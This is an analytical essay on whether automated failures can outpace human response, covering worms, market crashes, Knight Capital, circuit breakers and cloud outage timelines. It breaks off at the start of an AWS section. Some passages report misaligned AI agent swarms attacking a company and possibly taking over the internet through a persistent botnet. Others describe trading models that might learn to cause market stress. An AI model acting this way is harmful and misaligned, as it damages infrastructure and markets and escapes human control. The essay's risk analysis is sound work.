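# Machine-speed failures and human response time

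## The argument and its terms: spread time against response time

A machine-speed failure is one that spreads through automated systems faster than the people in charge of them can respond. Trading programs, power-grid controls, cloud services and networked computers act on one another's outputs without waiting for a person, so a fault can spread from one to many within minutes, and in financial markets sometimes in less than a second. People are slower because someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out roughly what it is, reach whoever has the authority to intervene, and then intervene. This worry goes back at least to 1960. It has returned with AI agents, because one agent's output can be the next agent's instructions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans, takes actions through tools, observes the results and repeats.

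### Premises and conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. Automated systems act in seconds or less.
2. A faulty output from one system becomes an input to the next, which acts on it before anyone has checked it.
3. People can stop the spread only after they have detected it, diagnosed it, coordinated with one another and acted, and this usually takes them minutes or hours.
4. So, past some speed of spread, the harm is done before people can stop it.

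The argument's premises are all empirical, and its conclusion follows from comparing two durations. Spread time is how long a fault takes to grow from its first effect to a given amount of harm. Response time is how long it takes, from that same first effect, to contain the fault effectively. If response time is longer, people act too late to prevent that harm. Nobody disputes this, but people can reasonably dispute whether a particular set of systems, such as AI agents working for many different firms, is past the critical speed.

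The easiest premise to accept is that automated systems act quickly, but it supports less than it seems to. A program that makes a decision every millisecond may still need a day to do serious damage if it must first wait for deliveries, payments or access.

The argument depends more on the claim that faults pass from system to system. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, describe a cascading failure as one in which the malfunction of one component sets off unwanted changes in others. They expect errors in one agent to cascade across the agents that depend on it, and small early mistakes to compound over a long task. They also argue that harmful behaviour can emerge from the interaction of agents that each work as intended, in which case there is no single faulty part to find. They make a good case that faults can spread, but they give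 no measured speeds, so it remains unclear whether people would have ten seconds or ten days to respond.

The evidence for human slowness has to come from records of real incidents, and response time varies a great deal with the system and the fault. The premise is also only about people. A fuse contains an electrical fault without anyone acting, so even if the conclusion is true of human responders, other means may still stop the failure.

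### From Wiener's car to Amodei's swarm

The core of the argument comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that this understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. Because people act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees.

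Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve this, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator of a machine that outpaces him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so that the patient cannot stand. Without timely feedback, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In present-day terms, he would have detected the fault promptly but not diagnosed it in time.

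In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsold stock because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The machine is slow, but the owner's information is slower, and the problem comes from the ratio between the two speeds. Wiener concluded that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

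Most of Wiener's examples pair one machine with one human. Faults that spread between machines entered the argument later. Caton's *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations* (2013), a paper for a NATO conference on cyber conflict, came closer to the modern version. Caton considered events shorter than about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to sense danger in an opponent's move, and pointed out that any response that fast has to be designed in advance. He also warned that standardised, tightly coupled systems are prone to extreme failures, a warning that would apply to standardised automatic defences too.

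The best-known current version of the argument is a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, connects it to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the passage reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei warns that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could within 6–12 months take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control), at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The passage gives a date and a damage figure but no rate of spread or comparison with defenders' speed. Later coverage added this comparison. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark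 Cyber Fears* describes a scenario in which agents spread "faster than humans can respond".

Security specialists disagree about the warning. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Jack Nelson of the software firm Ivanti, who thinks thousands of agents making merely "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify responds that the internet runs on disparate networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover nearly impossible, and asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that its proponents don't show the steps. Notch seems right about the missing steps. But a failure can spread faster than people can respond without reaching the entire internet, so Dhamani's objection weakens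 Amodei's forecast about scale much more than it weakens the argument from speed.

The argument concerns the time people have to respond once a fault has begun to spread, whereas Amodei's remedy would add time to prepare. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he hopes that slower development would allow "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability. That extra time would not by itself lengthen response time, though people might use it to build things that would.

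### The stages of a response

Response time has four parts. Detection ends when a person or a monitor registers that something is wrong, even if no one knows the cause. Diagnosis means identifying the cause well enough to choose an action that works, which doesn't require a full explanation. Coordination means finding the people with the relevant knowledge, access and authority, and getting them to agree. Action means carrying out the chosen step and waiting for it to take effect. The parts can overlap, as when one engineer phones a supplier while another reads the logs, so response time is their sum minus any overlap.

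Response time ends at containment, when the fault stops spreading. Containment sometimes needs very little diagnosis. For example, a technician can unplug a machine without knowing what is wrong with it. Repair, which restores normal service, comes afterwards and may take far longer.

The response time is compared with the intervention window, which is the time from the first effect to the point after which action no longer prevents a particular harm. A single event has a different window for each harm one might want to prevent.

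The SQL Slammer worm illustrates these terms. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its course from traffic that reached monitored blocks of internet addresses. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 percent of those vulnerable, within ten minutes. Its traffic overloaded networks, with consequences that included cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

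Many sites had begun to filter out the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. Conditions for the defenders were close to ideal. The worm was easy to detect because it generated so much traffic, and it had a distinctive signature on a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little important traffic used, so they could block it without breaking much else. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the ports that carry web pages, the filter might have done more damage than the worm. But even the earliest filters came long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could. The intervention window for stopping the worm from infecting most vulnerable computers was a few minutes, and the people responding missed it by a wide margin.

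### Prevention, extent and recovery

"People cannot respond in time" can mean that they cannot prevent the first harm, that they cannot limit its extent, or that they cannot recover from it. Writers often treat these as one claim, but each needs quite different evidence.

Failure to prevent the first harm has almost nothing to do with speed. A response begins with the first effect, so by definition it comes too late to prevent that effect, whether the failure is a slow leak or a fast worm. Prevention happens beforehand, often with plenty of time. In July 2002, about six months before the Slammer worm, a researcher discovered the flaw it would exploit, and Microsoft issued a patch before the flaw became public. Administrators who installed the patch in time did not need to react quickly when the worm spread.

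Speed matters mainly to the claim about extent. Moore and colleagues wrote that there was "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond to threats of this speed, and concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. Their finding is narrower than this wording suggests. Human filtering did nothing to limit the number of infected machines, but it did cut the flood of traffic, which had caused most of the disruption.

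Recovery depends mainly on whether the damage is reversible and whether anyone can find it. Slammer carried no destructive code, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a worse, hypothetical version that would stop scanning once it had infected everything and then lie dormant. Because that worm would be silent, defenders would probably need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never identify many of the compromised machines. Amodei's forecast combines a claim about extent ("the entire internet") with one about recovery ("persistent"), and evidence for rapid spread would support only the claim about extent.

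### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose the number of affected systems doubles every d minutes, starting from one. After t minutes there are 2^(t/d) of them, so growth from 1 to N takes

d × log₂(N).

Spreading from one system to 1,000 takes about ten doublings (log₂(1,000) is 9.97). At Slammer's reported early rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, that takes about 85 seconds, and an engineer on call may not have opened a laptop by then. With a doubling time of ten minutes, it takes about an hour and forty minutes, which gives a competent team a fair chance of responding in time.

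Containing a fault R minutes later multiplies its extent by 2^(R/d), from 2^(t/d) to 2^((t+R)/d), until the fault begins to run out of systems to affect. The table shows this calculation, with a row for Code Red, a 2001 worm whose population Moore and colleagues estimate doubled about every 37 minutes.

| Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 systems | One extra minute multiplies the extent by | One extra hour multiplies it by |
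|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer, early) | 85 seconds | 133 | no meaningful figure: everything is affected |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.07 | 64 |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 6 hours 9 minutes | 1.02 | 3.1 |

A minute lost to a confused phone call is therefore a rounding error in one kind of failure and the whole event in another.

Making the initial fault smaller helps little. If n systems fail at the outset, growth to N takes d × log₂(N/n), so halving n adds only one doubling time, which is ten minutes in the slower case and 8.5 seconds in Slammer's. Cutting the initial fault from a thousand systems to one adds 85 seconds at Slammer's rate. Halving how often faults begin is useful because it halves the number of incidents, but it gives people no more time to respond to each one. Doubling the doubling time, by contrast, doubles the time a failure takes to reach N. Halving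 the response time reduces the number of systems affected to its square root, so a failure that would have reached 1,000 systems stops at about 32.

Late detection shortens the time left to intervene. If a monitor raises an alarm once 100 systems have failed, and the aim is to stay below 1,000, 6.6 of the ten doublings have already happened. The remaining 3.3 leave 33 minutes at the slower rate, or 28 seconds at the faster one, for diagnosis, coordination and action together. Slammer may have had a slow start that went undetected. Moore wrote to a network operators' mailing list that if the first infected machines were on slow connections, they might have needed up to about an hour to find the next victim. He doubted that anyone would have flagged them at the time, since their scanning would have been well below the background noise of ordinary port scans. An hour that nobody could have noticed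 lengthens the calculated intervention window but gives responders no more time to act.

The 8.5-second doubling time has a margin of one second either way, so growth from one infected system to 1,000 would take 75 to 95 seconds. Moore and colleagues report this rate only for the first minute, and in slides in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Paxson and Moore claim the classic pattern only for about the first 40 seconds, which is fewer than five doublings. Nobody found the first infected machine either. "One to a thousand in 85 seconds" is therefore extrapolated from a measured rate rather than observed directly. The report also equates the 8.5-second figure with each copy of the worm infecting seven new machines a minute, but continuous growth at that pace would double the population about every six seconds, which would shorten the 85 seconds only to about a minute.

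### When growth is not exponential

Slammer picked addresses at random, so as it spread, more and more of its attempts landed on machines it had already infected. Such growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches the total. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, the growth rate is k × a × (1 − a), where k is the initial rate of growth. Once half the machines are infected, growth per infected machine has dropped by half. At an 8.5-second doubling time, a logistic spread from one machine through 75,000 would reach 90 percent in about two and three-quarter minutes. The real worm was also limited by network bandwidth. It spread fast because it sent copies of itself in single packets without waiting for replies, but within about three minutes those packets were competing for bandwidth.

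Cost can also slow a swarm's spread. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little ongoing cost, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off; if they use an open one, the attacker has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". These constraints would cap a swarm's size, or at least lengthen its doubling time, unless the agents learned to cover their own costs with stolen computing power.

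If each failed system brings down on average r others, and r is below one, the cascade dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − r) failures for each initial one. At r = 0.9, that total is ten. The extent stays about the same however slowly people respond. The claim that faults pass from one system to the next is therefore incomplete without a value for r, because faults that spread can still do very little harm.

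Other faults do harm at a constant rate. A single agent that wrongly cancels one order a second cancels 60 in a minute and 3,600 in an hour, so the damage grows in proportion to the delay. The fault in Wiener's bottle factory example is of this kind, and it still bankrupts the owner.

The worst case for human responders is a failure with no growth phase. When thousands of firms depend on one provider, its failure can make them all fail nearly at once, leaving no doubling time to measure. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel described something close to this when he told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Responders may then have almost no time to limit the extent of the failure, however slowly the agents work. The useful time is the time between the first sign of trouble at the provider and the moment its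 customers are affected.

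## Market crashes that unfold in seconds or minutes

Exchanges record the time of every trade, so markets offer some of the most precise evidence on how fast automated systems can fail and what people manage to do in the meantime.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

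Investors were already nervous that day because of bad news about Greece. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, where the volume of standing offers to buy had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. People decided to sell and chose the method, and a program placed the orders. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which the company had carried out partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

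Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. At 2:41 these programs began selling what they had bought, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster because it set its pace by volume. CFTC and SEC staff called this "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, so the high volume did not mean there were plenty of buyers. The E-mini lost more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes after 2:41.

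At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without anyone having to diagnose the problem. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM 2011), a sudden widening of the gap between buying and selling prices triggered it. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. The pause was meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. It coincided with the day's low. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program was still selling. The pause therefore seems to have broken the loop without removing what had started it.

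People played a larger part in what happened next, in the shares of individual companies. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. To do so, they had to assess whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost, and whether the exchanges might cancel the trades later. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and covered only some of their usual stocks. Others withdrew altogether. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm but hurt the market, because incoming sell orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a cent that nobody expects to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

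Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel trades that were 60 percent or more off, so sales at half price stood. People had failed to limit the slide in the four and a half minutes available, but they could still undo some of its worst results hours later.

The cause of the crash is still disputed, but the dispute doesn't affect the timing. According to Golub and colleagues, the data company Nanex examined the fund's trades and found that its program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers, and did most of its selling after the market had bottomed out. Nanex instead blamed floods of quotes and delays in the data feeds. Kirilenko and colleagues, using audit records that showed who traded with whom, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

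### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

People had minutes to respond to the Flash Crash, but Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for events too fast for people to respond to. The paper appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, with the events renamed "ultrafast extreme events". To count as a crash, a stock's price had to tick down at least ten times before ticking up, and to fall by more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1,500 milliseconds. The same criteria, applied to rises, defined a spike. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes in US stock prices between 2006 and 2011, or about twelve per trading day across the whole market.

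Johnson and colleagues also claim, more boldly, that the market behaves differently below human reaction time. They took all events longer than a given duration and tested whether the sizes followed a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate and no size is typical. The fit was very good for events longer than a second but broke down as they included shorter ones. They put the boundary at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. The figure for crashes matches the chess-grandmaster benchmark that Caton used. They concluded that below these durations people stop taking part and machines alone set prices. They suggested that the boundary is lower for crashes because most traders own shares, and so react to a sudden fall as quickly as they physically can.

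The "abrupt transition" is thus a difference between longer and shorter events, though readers could easily mistake it for the date when machines took over.

Johnson and colleagues explain the difference with a model of crowding. N agents, human or machine, watch the last m price movements, each recorded as up or down, and each agent plays whichever of its strategies has done best lately. The market as a whole has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. What matters is the ratio

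η = 2^(m+1) / N.

When η is above one, there are more strategies than agents, and few agents make the same move by coincidence. When η is below one, agents crowd into the same strategies and trade in the same direction at once. With 1,000 agents and an m of 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and the model's formula gives price fluctuations with a standard deviation of about 30, close to what 1,000 independent coin-flippers would produce. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the standard deviation is at least 144. The standard deviation grows in proportion to N in the crowded regime, but only with the square root of N in the uncrowded one.

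These equations don't include human reaction time. Johnson and colleagues assign the crowded regime to events below a second by arguing that very fast programs must be simple and can use little memory, so m must be small. In *Researchers find sudden rise* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson explains that ultrafast algorithms can do few things, so many of them end up doing the same thing and form a "cyber mob". That is plausible, but the trading data don't show it directly. In their paper, Johnson and colleagues invite other explanations and concede that choosing between them may take data on individual trades and exchanges.

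### Crowding, or one large order?

Golub and colleagues offered another explanation within the year. They examined 5,140 events that met the same definition, from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, and traced most of them to the rules for routing orders between exchanges.

US rules generally forbid an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. But this protection covers only the best quote at each exchange, not the offers queued behind it. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order, which executes immediately at a chosen exchange as long as the trader also sends orders to take the best quotes elsewhere. If the order is large and the chosen exchange has few standing offers, the order fills at worse and worse prices while better offers at other exchanges go unused.

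In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues attribute 67.9 percent of the events they studied to sweep orders and another 4.6 percent to exchanges' automatic routing, leaving 27.5 percent unclassified. On average, an event lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45 percent.

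If a single trader's sweep order can produce such an event, it doesn't require a crowd of algorithms or anything spreading between systems. That would seriously weaken Johnson's interpretation. Johnson and colleagues had argued that regulation was not the cause, since spikes were about as common as crashes and a rule aimed at falling prices would affect only crashes. That argument doesn't rule out the routing rules, which apply equally to buying and selling.

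The 68 percent figure is weaker evidence against crowding than it seems. Golub and colleagues could see which type of order traders had used but not who had sent it, so sweep orders from several programs would look the same as sweep orders from one. They also found that in 38 percent of the events, the best displayed quotes disappeared before anyone traded against them, faster than the public data feed could report. That looks like other programs reacting, though it falls well short of crowding. Golub and colleagues think high-frequency traders probably cause most of the events, given the speed and the kind of access required.

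The reaction-time boundary is the weakest part of the claim. The pattern may change between half a second and a second because people cannot react to faster events, or because the mix of orders changes. One sweep order finishes quickly, while a slower fall probably combines several. Neither group tested this. The timing of the events also suggests that market stress contributed, along with machine speed. A quarter of the 18,520 events fell in the three months from September 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed. October 2008 had 2,919, compared with an average of about 200 in the months that Golub and colleagues left out. Any stock crosses a 0.8 percent threshold more easily in a panic. That may also be why the ten most affected stocks were all those of financial companies, which Johnson and colleagues took as a hint of a hidden link between these events and the wider financial crisis.

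Prices can still lurch and recover before anyone can notice. The harm is usually modest. Golub and colleagues found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices across the market averaged 0.58 percent of the share price in the minute after such a swing, up from 0.24 percent before. The harm was greater when the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares in March 2012. A series of sweep orders took the price from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the offering later that day.

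### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Nobody could have stepped in during a crash of 400 milliseconds, but people at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had 45 minutes to do so, and arguably more than two hours. The details of the Knight case come from the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

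In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once activated it. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped once it had filled the whole order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

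The first sign came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived, so the firm lost 89 minutes when it could have fixed the problem at almost no cost.

Once the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen lagged under the heavy volume and did not display the limits it was supposed to help them watch. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

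Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was a natural step because the software had just gone live, but it exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and they began to malfunction like the eighth.

Knight Capital's trading system produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The errors also moved prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

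Unlike Slammer, which spread by doubling, this fault did harm at a fairly steady rate until the attempted fix raised the rate. Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing what Power Peg was, and doing so after five minutes would probably have kept the loss in the tens of millions. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

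### Automatic limits and their side effects

Two weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC's chair announced that regulators and exchanges were working on a rule to pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. The first pauses began in June 2010, and a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down began replacing them in 2013. For most large stocks, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Bands are wider for smaller stocks and near the close. Exchanges do not execute trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

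The bands would block a trade at one cent without waiting for a person. But the average event in Golub's sample moved the price by 2.45 percent, which the bands would usually allow.

Market-wide circuit breakers deal with larger falls. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 percent fall, and the Flash Crash did not reach it. Regulators have since lowered it. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 percent below the previous day's close, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. (The 15-minute halts do not apply late in the session.)

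The price bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, with mixed results, when share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of other shares. Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so these firms could neither value the baskets reliably nor protect themselves against losses. They quoted worse prices or did not trade, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which triggered more halts. Halts meant to contain trouble in one security had therefore helped spread it to others. The exchanges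 have since changed how they reopen a stock after a halt.

The market-wide halts look more successful, judging by their US record. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, and the index never reached the 13 percent threshold. It is hard to say how much the halts helped, because those days can't be rerun without them and central banks were intervening heavily in the same weeks.

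In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent move in the market and closed it for the day after a 7 percent move. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended it. One common explanation is a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The thresholds were also so close together that, after the first halt, a small further fall was enough to close the market. A circuit breaker is meant to give people time to respond, but it can leave them with less time if traders anticipate it.

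Pre-trade risk checks act earlier, at the broker. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when Power Peg was reactivated. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The case shows what happens without effective checks, but it is harder to measure how well checks work at firms that have them, because a blocked order causes no crash to study.

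### What financial authorities say about AI trading

Most of the programs in these cases followed fairly simple rules. Financial authorities are now asking whether trading systems that use more capable AI would make such episodes faster or more frequent, but their answers so far are mostly conjecture.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described two possible risks from AI in an issue of *Financial Stability in Focus*, neither of which it reported as having occurred. The first was that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together under stress, which is the same crowding argument that Johnson makes with equations. The second was that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

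The Committee had less dramatic evidence from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. UK financial firms described about 55 percent of their AI uses as involving some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent as fully autonomous. The survey covered every kind of use, from fraud detection to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading in particular, and AI use may well have changed in the two years since.

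The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI, with gaps in the data and no agreed definitions. If regulators don't yet know how many firms depend on the same model, they have no good way to estimate how many would sell at the same moment.

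## How long cloud outages take to detect, diagnose and repair

Market data show the timing of a failure more precisely than the timing of the response. Cloud providers, which rent computing, storage and networking to other firms, offer better evidence on the response. After a serious outage, many of them publish a timeline showing when the first alarm went off and when engineers understood the cause.

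The table covers seven outages, and every figure is the time since customers were first affected. Where a step has no exact time, "under" gives the latest time it could have happened, based on a later step that depended on it.

| Outage | Detected | Correctly diagnosed | Contained | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sign-in service, 28 September 2020 | within 5 min | under 2 h 30 min | about 2 h 30 min | over 4 h 30 min |
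| Microsoft network, 25 January 2023 | 4 min | 1 h 12 min | by 1 h 12 min, automatically | 5 h 35 min |
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | under 78 min | under 78 min | 78 min | about 99% of machines after nearly 11 days |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | "immediately" | 50 min | 2 h 37 min (original fault only) | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 56 min | 5 h 38 min |
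| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 3 min | under 24 min | 24 min | 25 min |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | under 3 h | 3 h for the lost servers, longer for the defect | 15 h, on part of the capacity | 23 h 50 min |

In five of the seven outages, engineers or their monitors detected a problem within about five minutes. Nearly all of the response time came after detection.

### Cloudflare: an internal fault that looked like an attack

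Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a list of traits called a "feature file". Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and rapidly sends it to every machine in its network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

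*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by Cloudflare's chief executive, describes how this file brought down much of the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that built the list had always returned the columns of one copy of the relevant table, but under the new permissions it returned the columns of two. The file normally held about 60 features, and the new file exceeded the fixed limit of 200 in the software that read it. Machines running the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned errors. Machines on the older version stayed up but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that had chosen to block bots turned away real people.

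Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so only part of the database cluster had it. The query ran every five minutes, and produced a bad file if it ran on a part with the change and a good file otherwise. The whole network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when a bad one did. If each run used a random machine, and a share p of the machines had the change, two successive files would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the rollout is half complete. The gradual rollout therefore made the symptoms more erratic than changing every machine at once would have.

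The team suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, because the failure came and went as attacks do and internal faults usually don't. There had also been a recent run of very large attacks. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page went down too. Because that page runs entirely on other companies' equipment, some of the engineers took its failure as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

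The symptoms also pointed to the wrong component. An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, an engineer began investigating a minute later, and the incident call opened at 11:35. Engineers first saw a storage service called Workers KV responding badly, so they spent the next hour and a half trying to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Meanwhile, Cloudflare's debugging tools, which attach extra information to each unexpected error, were using so much processing power that they slowed the network further.

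At 13:05 the team routed Workers KV and a login service around the failing software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37, about half an hour later, they were confident that the feature file was the cause. It took another 47 minutes to stop the system from producing and distributing new files. Meanwhile, several groups worked on different repairs in parallel and tested an older version of the file before sending it out. The good file went out worldwide at 14:30, and the last affected services recovered at 17:06.

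Prince gives two starting times for the outage, 11:20 in the narrative and 11:28 in the timeline, which lists the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. The table uses 11:28. Counting from 11:20 adds eight minutes to both durations, which raises detection from three minutes to 11 but makes little difference to diagnosis, which goes from 2 hours 9 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes.

Cloudflare failed again on 5 December, for 25 minutes. According to the company, engineers were changing how its firewall reads web requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so they switched it off through a configuration system that reaches the entire network within seconds. This triggered an old bug in the traffic software. The second change went out at 08:47 UTC and had its full effect by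 08:48, on customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the team to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later.

The December fault spread at least as fast as the November one, and detection again took about three minutes, but the December fault was easier to diagnose. Its errors began the moment the change went out and stayed constant, so the latest change was the obvious likely cause. The November errors began some twenty minutes after the change and were intermittent. The fast configuration channel also sped up the December repair by carrying the reversal everywhere in about a minute.

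### AWS: twelve more hours after the fix

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud provider. Late on 19 October 2025, systems in its northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The problem was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates service names into numerical addresses.

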